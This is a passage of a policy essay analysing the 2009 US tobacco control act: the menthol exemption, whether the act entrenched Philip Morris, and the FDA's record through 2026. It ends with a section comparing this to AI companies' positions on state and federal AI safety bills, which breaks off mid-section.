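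The evidence against menthol was suggestive but incomplete. Black smokers smoked fewer cigarettes a day and started later than white smokers, yet lost twice as many years of life before age 65. Public health officials suspected menthol was part of the reason. Some studies suggested that menthol smokers took in more dangerous compounds and found it harder to quit. The companies denied that menthol added to the risks of smoking.

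This uncertainty was a reason to let the FDA decide, but it does not explain why Congress treated other flavours differently. Congress banned strawberry and chocolate cigarettes without requiring the FDA to show that each flavour was harmful. To ban menthol, the agency would have to gather evidence, write a rule and defend it in court. The Congressional Research Service thought the agency might need more definitive evidence than was available.

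The final law kept the exemption but preserved the FDA's power to act on menthol. It also required a new scientific committee to report within a year of its creation on how menthol affected public health, including among children, African Americans and Hispanics. Under the U.S. Code, communities can ask for help in preventing underage smoking, including where minors disproportionately use menthol. But Congress set no deadline for the FDA to decide whether to ban menthol. The health groups that accepted the exemption settled for a possible later ban because insisting on an immediate one might have kept the whole bill from passing.

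### Passage in 2009

By June 2007 the bill had 51 sponsors in the Senate and 181 in the House, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Majority of U.S. Senate Sponsors Bill to Grant FDA Authority* (2007). The House passed it by 326 to 102 in July 2008, but the White House signalled that President George W. Bush would veto it, and the Senate never took it up.

Barack Obama, who had sat on the Senate committee that held the 2007 hearing, became president in January 2009, and his administration strongly supported the bill. The House passed it again by 298 to 112 on 2 April, and the Senate passed an amended version by 79 to 17 on 11 June. The House accepted the Senate's version the next day by 307 to 97, and Obama signed it on 22 June 2009.

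The main health groups stayed together this time largely because the bill did not limit lawsuits. The Lung Association had helped lead the opposition to any legal protection for the industry in 1998, but in 2007 it joined the Campaign, the Cancer Society and the Heart Association in a statement supporting the FDA bill. After the Supreme Court's 2000 decision, the groups also could no longer reject a federal bill in the hope that the courts would uphold the FDA's authority.

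Their unity alone does not explain why the bill passed, since the Campaign and its allies had also supported it when it failed in 2004 and 2008. The bill avoided several disputes that had hurt the McCain bill. It had no large tax increase for Republicans to attack and no fund of tobacco money for senators to divide, and Congress had already bought out the tobacco farmers in 2004. The largest cigarette company lobbied for it, whereas the industry had campaigned against the McCain bill in 1998. In 2009, unlike the year before, the president was also willing to sign it.

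## Whether the 2009 Act protected the market leader

When the Senate passed the forerunner of the 2009 Act in July 2004, David Howard of R.J. Reynolds called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". He said it could take away many of the ways Reynolds reached adult smokers, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Philip Morris's lawyer Mark Berlind answered that every legitimate company would come to see the benefits of FDA involvement.

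By May 2009 the charge was more specific. *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009) put Philip Morris's share of the market at about 51 percent and Reynolds's at about 28 percent. Maura Payne, a Reynolds spokeswoman, said that if companies can communicate less with customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place". She also expected the rules on new products to make it very hard to launch any product, including less harmful ones. A Senate Republican aide thought Philip Morris was large enough to absorb costs that would hurt smaller companies. Altria denied that the bill favoured anyone.

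Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Higgins that the bill might strengthen Philip Morris, but said public health depended on the size of the whole tobacco market rather than one company's share of it. On that view, the Act could be worth passing even if it helped Philip Morris.

The Act might have protected Philip Morris in four ways. Its advertising limits might have kept smokers with the brands they knew. Its cut-off date let older cigarettes stay on sale while new ones needed clearance. Small companies might have been unable to afford the applications for clearance or the fees that funded the FDA's work.

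Philip Morris had not asked for the strictest of these barriers. Tan and colleagues found that around 2000 the company argued for allowing any new product on sale as long as it did not make smoking more hazardous. Its rivals did not always think it had a clever plan, either. Barker quotes a veteran lobbyist for a competitor who said in 2002, "I find their positions to be nuts." But a law can help a company that did not design it, so what happened after 2009 is the better test of whether the Act protected Philip Morris.

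### Who sued

Reynolds, Lorillard and Commonwealth Brands were among the companies that challenged the Act's marketing limits and warnings in a Kentucky federal court in August 2009. Philip Morris did not join them. In 2012 an appeals court upheld most of the Act but struck down the rule that would have limited most advertisements to black text on a white background.

According to Altria's *2010 Annual Report*, Philip Morris and others sued New York City in June 2010 over a rule that made shops display graphic warnings about smoking. A judge struck the rule down that December because federal law preempted it. Philip Morris's sister companies in smokeless tobacco also sued the city, arguing that the 2009 Act barred it from banning flavoured products, but a judge refused to block that ban while the case continued.

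Philip Morris had spent nine years presenting itself as the company that wanted regulation, and a suit against the Act would have ruined that claim even if the Act hurt its business. Whether a company sued therefore does not reliably show what it stood to lose. Philip Morris did sue the FDA in 2015, when it joined Reynolds in a case over how far a company could change a label or pack size before the FDA treated the product as new, so the rules on new products were a nuisance to the market leader too.

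### Advertising limits

Philip Morris fought the advertising restrictions that states proposed before the MSA, but by 2003 those rules had become a large barrier to other brands taking Marlboro's customers, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The company's new worry was cheap brands such as Bronco and Roger, made by small companies.

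There is some international evidence that advertising bans help established companies. Countries adopted bans at different times between 2001 and 2017, and Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, compared the change in market concentration in countries that adopted a ban with the change in those that did not. Her measure is the index that Viscusi and Hersch calculated for the United States, but on a scale where a monopoly scores 1 instead of 10,000. Bans raised the index by 0.06 from an average of 0.44, or about 13 percent. Comprehensive bans had a stronger effect, and limited restrictions had little or none.

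The American limits were closer to the second group. The MSA had closed most traditional advertising channels ten years earlier, and the 2012 court decision removed one of the Act's main additions. Going by Mirza's results, the Act itself probably had little effect on brand shares.

The Act also left companies free to compete on price, where most of their marketing money already went. Payments to shops and wholesalers to lower prices made up 93.4 percent of the industry's marketing spending in 2019, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*. Price promotions had taken about the same share in 2005. If the Act had shut down an important form of competition, that share should have changed.

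### The cut-off date and the routes to market

The rules on new products were a much bigger change. Any cigarette on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on sale without review. A company that wanted to sell a newer one or alter an old one needed FDA clearance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained the process in *New Tobacco Products* (2013).

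Most companies used a route called substantial equivalence. The company compares its cigarette with one that was on sale on the cut-off date, or with one that the FDA has already cleared by this route. It must show that the two have the same characteristics, or that the differences raise no new questions for public health. The FDA then takes three steps:

1. Staff check that the product is of a type the agency regulates.
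2. They check that the report is complete, and write to the company if anything is missing. In 2012 the FDA cut the time for a reply from 60 days to 30.
3. Chemists, toxicologists and other scientists compare the two products and may ask for more tests. The agency then clears the new product or refuses it.

The law sets no deadline for these reviews. A company with old cigarettes of its own can use one for the comparison and knows exactly what is in it. A newcomer can use another company's cigarette but has to find out how that company makes it. The route is therefore easier for every established manufacturer, including Reynolds and Lorillard. It is also easier for products that resemble older ones, which helps a company with satisfied customers more than one trying to win them over with something different.

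A cigarette that is not similar enough needs a full premarket application. The company must report on the product's health risks and show that selling it would meet the Act's public health standard. The evidence must cover how the product's risks compare with those of other products and whether it would make current users more or less likely to quit. The FDA is supposed to decide within 180 days. Industry representatives told GAO that small manufacturers (those with fewer than 350 employees) could not afford the required clinical trials. They had an interest in saying so, but no company of any size had filed such an application by January 2013.

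Congress also created a shortcut for minor changes, such as adding, removing or adjusting an additive. A company can use it only for a product it already sells, so it doesn't help newcomers.

The rules initially allowed a company to launch a cigarette after the cut-off date and keep selling it during the review, as long as the product was on the market before 22 March 2011 and the FDA received the report by that day. The agency received 3,165 of these reports, 3,115 of them in the last three weeks. It gave priority to products that were waiting to go on sale, and did not begin scientific review of the others until May 2013.

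During this period, Philip Morris introduced Marlboro Special Blend in early 2010 and Marlboro Skyline Menthol at the end of the year. Altria credited the two with helping to raise Marlboro's market share by 0.8 percentage points in 2010. Rivals had the same opportunity, but a company needed factories, distributors and shop space to launch a cigarette that quickly, and newcomers had none of these.

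### How many new cigarettes the FDA cleared

The FDA made its first decisions on 25 June 2013, four years after the Act became law. It ruled on six of the 3,788 equivalence reports it had received by January 2013, clearing two products and refusing four. The six had been waiting since the autumn of 2011. GAO attributed the delays to incomplete reports and the FDA's need to hire and train staff, and criticised the agency for having no target dates for its decisions.

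More recent figures show how much easier it is to adjust an old cigarette than to get a new one cleared. In the table, the figures for equivalence reports come from the FDA's *SE Acceptance Phase Metrics* (2025), and those for minor changes come from its *EX REQ Metrics for Acceptance and Review/Action Phases* (2026) and a companion release. The fiscal years end in September, and the FDA says some of the counts are accurate only to within 10 percent.

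| Fiscal year | Cigarettes cleared as equivalent | Cigarettes cleared as minor changes | Refused by either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 105 | 183 | 71 |
| 2021 | 15 | 117 | 10 |
| 2022 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 2023 | 16 | 641 | 70 |
| 2024 | 3 | 53 | 33 |
| 2025 | 2 | 45 | 653 |
| Total | 151 | 1,079 | 837 |

The FDA found 151 cigarettes equivalent to existing products, and for each of these it cleared seven minor changes. Smokers would not have recognized most of the 151 as new brands, since each had to closely resemble an existing product. The counts are not broken down by company, so we cannot tell from them whether Philip Morris did better than Reynolds.

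The FDA refused only 24 equivalence reports outright in six years, but companies withdrew 533 over the same period, 367 of them in 2024 alone. Some may have given up waiting. *System Overload*, a trade-press analysis by McDonald (2024), reports that in October 2023 the FDA admitted it had not carried out even the first check on any equivalence report filed after 8 September 2020. McDonald estimated that the agency would need more than six years to clear that backlog, compared with 16 months for minor changes. Philip Morris could keep selling its existing Marlboros while it waited, but a newcomer would have nothing to sell.

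Full applications for cigarettes hardly exist. Companies filed six between October 2019 and September 2025, according to figures from the FDA (2025).

### User fees

The fees are the weakest part of the argument that the Act protected Philip Morris because, unlike a flat fee, they don't favour the largest company. The FDA divides its tobacco costs among manufacturers and importers according to market share, so a company that sells a tenth as many cigarettes as Philip Morris pays about a tenth as much.

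The fees were also small. By Altria's account, they cost Philip Morris $38 million in 2009 and $134 million in 2010, or about 2 cents for each of the 7 billion packs it sold in 2010. The total that Congress authorised rose from $235 million in fiscal year 2010 to $712 million from 2019 onwards, so the charge per pack has gone up for every company.

### Market shares since 2009

If the Act helped Philip Morris against its rivals, the company's market share should have risen after 2009, or at least stopped falling. The table gives shares of US cigarette sales in percent. The figures up to 2005 come from Viscusi and Hersch. Those for 2007 and 2008 come from a company press release reposted by Snus News (2009) and from Altria's annual report for 2008. Later figures come from Altria's reports for 2010, 2013 and 2018, and from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026).

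| Year | Philip Morris, all brands | Marlboro |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 49.4 | – |
| 2003 | 50.4 | – |
| 2005 | 48.7 | – |
| 2007 | 50.6 | 41.0 |
| 2008 | 50.7 (later revised to 50.9) | 41.6 (later revised to 41.9) |
| 2009 | 49.9 | 41.8 |
| 2010 | 49.8 | 42.6 |
| 2013 | About half | – |
| 2018 | – | 43.1 |
| 2025, third quarter | – | 40.5 |
| 2026, third quarter | – | 39.5 |

Philip Morris lost a percentage point of market share in the year the Act passed and did not regain it in 2010. The loss came almost entirely from its smaller brands, and part of it was deliberate, because the company was concentrating on Marlboro. In 2010 it cancelled a 21-cent discount to wholesalers on Basic, its main cheap brand, and its sales of discount cigarettes fell by 17 percent. According to Altria, Marlboro gained 0.7 points between 2008 and 2010, and in 2011 it slipped from its record share.

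Payne predicted that existing trends would continue. Marlboro had gained 0.6 percentage points of market share in 2008. At that rate its share would have reached almost 48 percent by 2018, but it was 43.1 percent that year, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was lower than before the Act. Philip Morris's total share has probably fallen as well, since Marlboro accounted for more than four fifths of it in 2010.

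The Act may have helped Philip Morris keep its secure position, but it did not create that position. Defenders of the charge could point out that a brand whose market share stays between 39 and 44 percent for nearly twenty years is remarkably secure. But Philip Morris was just as secure before the Act, when it kept about half the market despite a price war with discount brands and the merger of its two largest rivals.

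Small companies seem to have lost market share. In 2005 companies outside the five largest had about 8 percent of cigarette sales, after several years of growth. By 2022 five companies had 95 percent, according to *Mapping of US tobacco industry*. These figures come from different sources, which may not count small sellers in the same way, and the Act was not the only pressure on small companies. States had closed the loophole that let regional sellers reclaim most of their escrow deposits under the MSA. Reynolds also bought Lorillard in 2015, which raised the combined share of the leading companies without any new barrier to entry. Still, a clearance system that approved almost no new cigarettes for years would be expected to reduce small companies' share.

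### Prices and profits

A company protected from competition can also raise its prices without losing market share, and Philip Morris's profit per pack did rise. The last row below shows Altria's operating income from cigarettes per pack sold.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes sold (billions) | 169.4 | 148.7 | 140.8 |
| Operating income ($ millions) | 4,866 | 5,055 | 5,451 |
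| Income per pack (cents) | 57 | 68 | 77 |

An increase of 20 cents a pack in two years is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks, because the largest price rises came in February and March 2009, three months before the Act passed. In those months Philip Morris added 80 cents to the list price of Marlboro, ahead of a federal tax increase of 62 cents, so it passed on about 130 percent of the tax increase. Cigarette makers had often raised prices by more than a tax increase before. Philip Morris had also been cutting its discounts to wholesalers throughout 2008.

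After the Act, Marlboro's maker raised the brand's list price three more times by the end of 2010, by 22 cents in total. The costs of closing a North Carolina factory had reduced profit in 2009, and manufacturing had become cheaper, so some of the extra profit in 2010 did not come from higher prices. The Act may have made the later price rises less risky for the company, but their timing is also consistent with how a few large sellers with addicted customers ordinarily behave.

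Shareholders of Altria, Philip Morris's parent, earned a return of 39.1 percent in 2009, according to Altria. That beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies, as Altria's shares had in each of the previous nine years. The 2009 return also reflects the tax increase, the recovery from the financial crisis and Altria's purchase of a large smokeless tobacco company, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Act. A fair test would track the shares of Altria, Reynolds and Lorillard on the days when the bill became more or less likely to pass. If investors believed the Act would protect Altria from its rivals, Altria's shares should have risen and the other two companies' shares should have fallen when passage became more likely, with the reverse when it became less likely.

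### Vapes and nicotine pouches

Cigarettes have become a smaller part of the tobacco business. They made up 68 percent of the US tobacco market in 2022, compared with 5 percent for pouches and similar oral nicotine products and 4 percent for vapes, according to *Mapping of US tobacco industry*. Marlboro can lose customers and still keep its share of the cigarette market if smokers of all brands switch to other products at the same rate. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Altria's cigarette shipments fell by an estimated 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while its pouch brand, on!, lost market share.

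Vapes are the best evidence of how the full application works as a barrier, because almost none can use the equivalence route. After the FDA extended its authority to them in 2016, companies filed applications for more than 26 million vaping products, over 17 million of them in a single submission. *Cross-sectional comparison of sociodemographic and tobacco use characteristics of U.S. adults* reports that the FDA had authorised 39 by July 2025, all from four manufacturers. The FDA's acting tobacco director said in April 2026 that the agency had cut its backlog by about 70 percent in a year, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Tobacco Chief Highlights Progress, Challenges in Product Reviews and Enforcement* (2026).

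The leading authorised vape brand, Vuse, belongs to Reynolds, which had called the bill anti-competitive, and not to Philip Morris's parent, Altria. Vuse had 35.6 percent of sales in the shops that researchers track. Juul, in which Altria bought a stake in 2018, was second with 19.7 percent. The FDA refused Juul's products in 2022, but they stayed on sale while the company appealed, and by July 2025 Juul was one of the four authorised manufacturers. Many smaller companies ignored the rules. By October 2022 the FDA had sent more than 440 warning letters to sellers of illegal vapes, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general of the federal health department.

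The figures therefore support the charge that the Act protected established cigarette companies from new ones, but not the charge that it helped Philip Morris gain on Reynolds. Reynolds's old brands received the same exemption as Marlboro, and its lawyers and scientists could handle the same applications. Philip Morris probably still gained the most money from the barrier to new cigarettes, because it had the most sales to protect.

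## What the FDA did with its powers, 2009 to 2026

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had argued that the size of the whole tobacco market mattered more than Philip Morris's share of it. That market shrank after 2009, but the FDA's rules caused only part of the decline, because the most ambitious of them never took effect.

### Smoking rates before and after the Act

The CDC runs the two surveys behind these figures, the National Health Interview Survey for adults and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey for students.

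| | 1997 | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoked | 24.7% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| High school students who had smoked in the past month | 36.4% | 19.5% | 3.8% |

Adult smoking fell by about 4 percentage points in the twelve years before the Act and by about 9 in the twelve years after it. Student smoking fell by about 17 points before the Act and about 16 after, but the earlier period starts in 1997, a peak year for teenage smoking, which makes its decline look larger.

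The faster fall among adults has several possible causes besides the Act. A large federal tobacco tax increase took effect just before the Act passed in 2009, and states and cities kept raising taxes and banning smoking indoors. Vapes spread during the 2010s, giving smokers another source of nicotine and teenagers something else to try. Because most smokers start before 18, the drop in teenage smoking before 2009 would have kept lowering the adult rate for decades without any new law.

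The Act also applied to the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it, but they can study single provisions. Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko (2017) compared surveys of teenagers from before and after the ban on fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes. Teenagers became 17 percent less likely to smoke cigarettes, but more of them used menthols, cigars and pipes, and the use of any tobacco fell by only about 6 percent. These changes are hard to separate from the effects of the tax increase of the same year.

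### Sales and marketing

The rules that Congress had largely written itself took effect fastest. The flavour ban began in September 2009. The FDA reissued most of its 1996 rule in March 2010, and the reissued rule took effect that June, along with the ban on terms such as "light". The agency held back the ban on outdoor advertising near schools, which lawyers had expected the courts to reject.

These rules probably did some good, but state law and the MSA already banned or restricted much of what they covered. Congress made a larger change in December 2019 when it raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, which the Act had barred the FDA from doing.

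The agency's power to fine violators is now in doubt. A federal court in Texas ruled in 2025 that a company facing a fine under the Act has a right to a jury trial, as Horvath (2026) reports in *Top Food and Drug Cases, 2025*. The case is on appeal. If the ruling stands, fining anyone who contests the penalty will be slower and more expensive for the FDA.

### Graphic warnings

Congress wrote nine warnings into the Act and gave the FDA until 22 June 2011 to add colour pictures to them. The agency published its rule that day. The warnings would have covered the top half of the front and back of every pack and included a phone number for help with quitting. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down under the First Amendment because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would directly reduce smoking.

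The FDA took seven years to propose a replacement. During that time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025), the agency drafted 15 new warnings and tested them against the nine in the Act. One group of participants read all nine of Congress's warnings, and each of the other groups read eight of them plus one new one. Ten of the 15 did significantly better than Congress's wording at telling people something they did not know. The final rule, issued in March 2020, required 11 warnings and kept only two of the original nine. Several of the new ones covered less familiar harms, such as cataracts and type 2 diabetes.

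The FDA also changed the stated purpose of the warnings. It said the rule aimed only to improve public understanding, and that getting people to quit, or not to start, was "not the purpose." This made the rule easier to defend in court, since the FDA no longer had to prove an effect on smoking. It also left the rule without any estimate of lives saved, as Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, points out in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026). Califf believes the delay may cost thousands of lives and cites the 140 countries that already require such warnings, but he gives no estimate for the United States either.

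The new approach survived the First Amendment challenge in March 2024, when the federal appeals court for Texas and two neighbouring states upheld the rule. R.J. Reynolds and the other companies then argued that the rule conflicted with the wording of the Act, and on 18 August 2026 the same court agreed that they were likely to win. Judge Don Willett wrote in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that a law requiring "one of the following labels" and listing nine does not let the agency demand 11. The FDA had relied on another clause, which lets it "adjust" the text of the warnings if the change would improve public understanding.

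Philip Morris had endorsed larger and more explicit warnings when it backed the bill in 2004, but in December 2024 it sued to stop the FDA's warnings. When the FDA first proposed 13 warnings, the company had asked for 12 or nine, mainly on the grounds that so many would be hard to print in equal numbers. By the time it sued, it was arguing that more than nine would be illegal. The Georgia judge rejected that argument but threw out the rule in August 2025 because the FDA had not made public important data behind it. In April 2026 Philip Morris urged an appeals court to uphold the decision (Caulder, 2026, *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*).

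So American packs still carry small text warnings on the side, in a format from 1985. Few smokers pay attention to them, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* (Gravely, Meng and colleagues, 2023). In its survey, 45 percent of current and former smokers wanted picture warnings in 2020.

The courts caused much of this delay, but the FDA was mostly responsible for the seven years between the first rule's defeat and the second proposal. It also took an avoidable risk by rewriting Congress's list of nine warnings. If the FDA had put new pictures beside the original nine, there would have been no grounds for the objection that succeeded in August 2026. Califf calls the difference between nine and 11 warnings "trivial". That is true of its effect on health, but it was also a reason to keep the original nine.

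### Menthol

The scientific committee that Congress ordered to study menthol reported in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market "would benefit public health". It estimated that by 2020 menthol cigarettes would have led 2.3 million people to start smoking. Menthol masks the harshness of smoke, which makes it easier for beginners to continue. FDA scientists reached similar conclusions in 2013, and health groups formally petitioned for a ban that year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief of Amici Curiae Medical and Public Health Groups* (2024).

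The FDA did not propose a ban for another nine years. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, promised one in 2018 but left the following year. The agency committed to a date only in April 2021, when a court ordered it to answer the petition, according to FDA Law Blog's *Into the Ashtray* (2025). It issued the proposal on schedule in April 2022.

The menthol rule had the best estimate of its likely effect of any rule the FDA attempted. The FDA cited models in which smoking would fall by 15 percent within 40 years if menthol cigarettes were no longer available. Over that period, between 324,000 and 654,000 people would avoid an early death, including 92,000 to 238,000 African Americans. That is an average of about 8,000 to 16,000 people a year, though few early deaths would be avoided in the first years. Cigarette companies replied that smugglers would supply menthol cigarettes. If they did, the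 benefit would be smaller.

The proposal drew more than 175,000 comments and divided groups that spoke for Black Americans. The National Medical Association, which represents Black doctors, later sued the FDA for taking too long. An association of Black police executives opposed the ban because it expected more confrontations between police and Black smokers. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that the ban would criminalise the market and worsen mass incarceration, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2025). The proposal covered manufacture and sale, so police would have had no new reason to arrest someone for smoking a menthol, but they could still have pursued people who sold menthols illegally.

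In October 2023 the FDA sent its final rule banning menthol cigarettes to the White House, which never approved it, as Christensen reports in *Trump administration withdraws proposed menthol ban*. In April 2024, seven months before the presidential election, the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, said the rule would take "significantly more time". The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 21 January 2025, its second day in office. A ban would have cost companies such as Altria billions of dollars a year in revenue, according to Reuters' *Trump administration withdraws FDA plan to ban menthol cigarettes* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Tobacco Groups Drop Suit Over FDA Delay in Banning Menthol* (2025) reports that the health groups dropped their lawsuit in October 2025 and turned to local campaigns.

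No court blocked the menthol rule; the FDA was responsible for most of the first ten years of delay, and the White House for the final fifteen months. The 2009 bargain made both delays possible because it set no deadline, so every later administration could put off the decision without legal consequences.

### Nicotine

Many researchers consider the power to cut nicotine the most important in the Act. Jamie Tam of Rutgers University calls a nicotine limit "the ultimate tobacco end game strategy" in Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*.

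The FDA took its first formal step toward a nicotine limit in March 2018, nearly nine years after it gained the power to set one. In November 2019, some months after Gottlieb left, the government dropped the plan from its list of upcoming rules. Altria's shares rose 3.1 percent that day, according to Fortune (2019), while those of Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro abroad, rose 1 percent. One day's trading proves little, but we would expect such a gap if investors thought an American nicotine limit would hurt Altria.

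The Biden administration revived the plan in 2022. Mitch Zeller, who was about to retire as head of the FDA's tobacco centre, gave the White House a timetable that he thought it could meet if officials reviewed the rule quickly. He told CBS News that he did not know why they had failed to finish it. Califf, then commissioner, explained the delay by saying that companies were fighting the warnings rule "tooth and nail" and that the research on nicotine had to be "airtight" before the FDA faced them in court. His explanation fits Barker's prediction that the threat of lawsuits would slow the agency, but it does not explain why the proposal, which companies could not yet challenge in court, had to wait until the administration's last week.

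The FDA finally published its proposed rule, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), on 16 January, four days before President Biden left office. The rule would cap nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a small fraction of the usual amount, and give companies two years to comply. The Trump administration accepted comments until 15 September 2025 and has not issued a final rule. Tam thought the rule might be "de-prioritized for the current term" but could return later.

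The lack of a deadline contributed to this delay. The FDA met its 2011 deadline for graphic warnings, and it acted on menthol within a year of committing to a date under a court order. Nobody set a date for nicotine, and the plan stopped and restarted as commissioners and presidents changed. The Act's ban on reducing nicotine to zero, which some health groups had regretted, did not cause the delay, because the FDA never came close to that limit.

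### The tobacco centre in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the federal health department dismissed thousands of FDA employees. The tobacco centre lost its director, Brian King, and many of the people who drafted its rules. Fees from tobacco companies fund the centre, so the cuts saved the federal government little money, but they made it harder for the centre to write complicated rules such as a nicotine limit.

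The centre was already struggling with vapes, much as the Act's critics had feared. In 2017, to ease its backlog, the FDA allowed most vapes to stay on sale without authorisation. Health groups sued, and a federal judge found that the agency had exceeded its authority and given manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law", according to ACS CAN, the Cancer Society's lobbying arm. Meanwhile, teenage vaping had risen sharply.

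The FDA adopted a similar policy in May 2026. It said it would not give priority to enforcement against certain vapes and nicotine pouches once their applications had passed an initial check, which does not examine the health evidence. Its stated aim was to replace illegal products with ones it could supervise. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that current and former officials expected the looser rules to bring hundreds more products to the market. In July the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) sued, arguing that the FDA was repeating its 2017 mistake.

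The looser policy on vapes is the best evidence for the critics' forecast that the industry would capture the FDA, since large companies with lawyers and completed applications stood to gain from it. But capture does not explain the agency's conduct well for most of the period. A captured FDA would probably not have proposed to ban a third of the cigarette market or to remove most of the nicotine from the rest. Companies had more success with judges and the White House than with the FDA, and the looser policy came only after a change of administration.

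On 2 September 2026 two Altria subsidiaries, the pouch maker Helix Innovations (2026) and the vape maker NJOY, sued the FDA in Texas together with several retailers. Some of their applications had been waiting for more than 2,270 days, although the Act allows only 180. The companies blame a 2021 rule under which the 180 days start only when the FDA decides that an application is complete. In the complaint, they say they want a review system with "high standards and rigorous science", which is close to what Philip Morris had said since 2000.

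The delay is real, and the companies' complaint about unauthorised foreign competitors is fair. But they also asked the court to stop the FDA from enforcing the review requirement against any of their products that had waited longer than 180 days. That would let them sell those products until the agency finished its reviews, without any finding that they met the Act's public health standard. On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider changing the 2021 rule, and cited the lawsuit as one of its reasons.

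## AI developers that endorse regulation of their own industry, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the AI industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, a proposed law that would cover the company.

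Most leading developers have since supported regulation in general, but their positions on particular bills have varied much more. Besides OpenAI, the main companies are Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the chatbot Claude; Google; Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models; and Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

### Three state bills and whom they covered

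California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California.

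Anthropic asked for amendments to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in July 2024, and legislators accepted many of them. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Elon Musk called it "a tough call" but said that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

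A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which required much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already accepted European or federal safety commitments.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried at the time that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

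| | Computing power used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Computing cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | More than 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million |

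An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A fast AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 such chips would need almost four months at full speed to reach 10^26.

The change from a threshold based on training cost to one based on revenue meant lighter duties for new companies. SB 1047 would have covered a start-up that raised $200 million and spent most of it training one model, even before it had any customers. Under SB 53, the same start-up has some basic reporting duties, and the heavier ones begin only when its revenue passes $500 million.

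### State law and federal law

The developers differed more over preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That spring Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times because it came with no federal standard, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

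In 2026 both companies proposed a standard to Congress. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the week Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei followed with an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to aircraft, which must pass outside tests before sale. Under his plan, as summarised in The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), models above a computing threshold would undergo tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

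Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would provide for licensed outside evaluators and preempt state laws on frontier AI. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the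 results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the objections of AI safety advocates:

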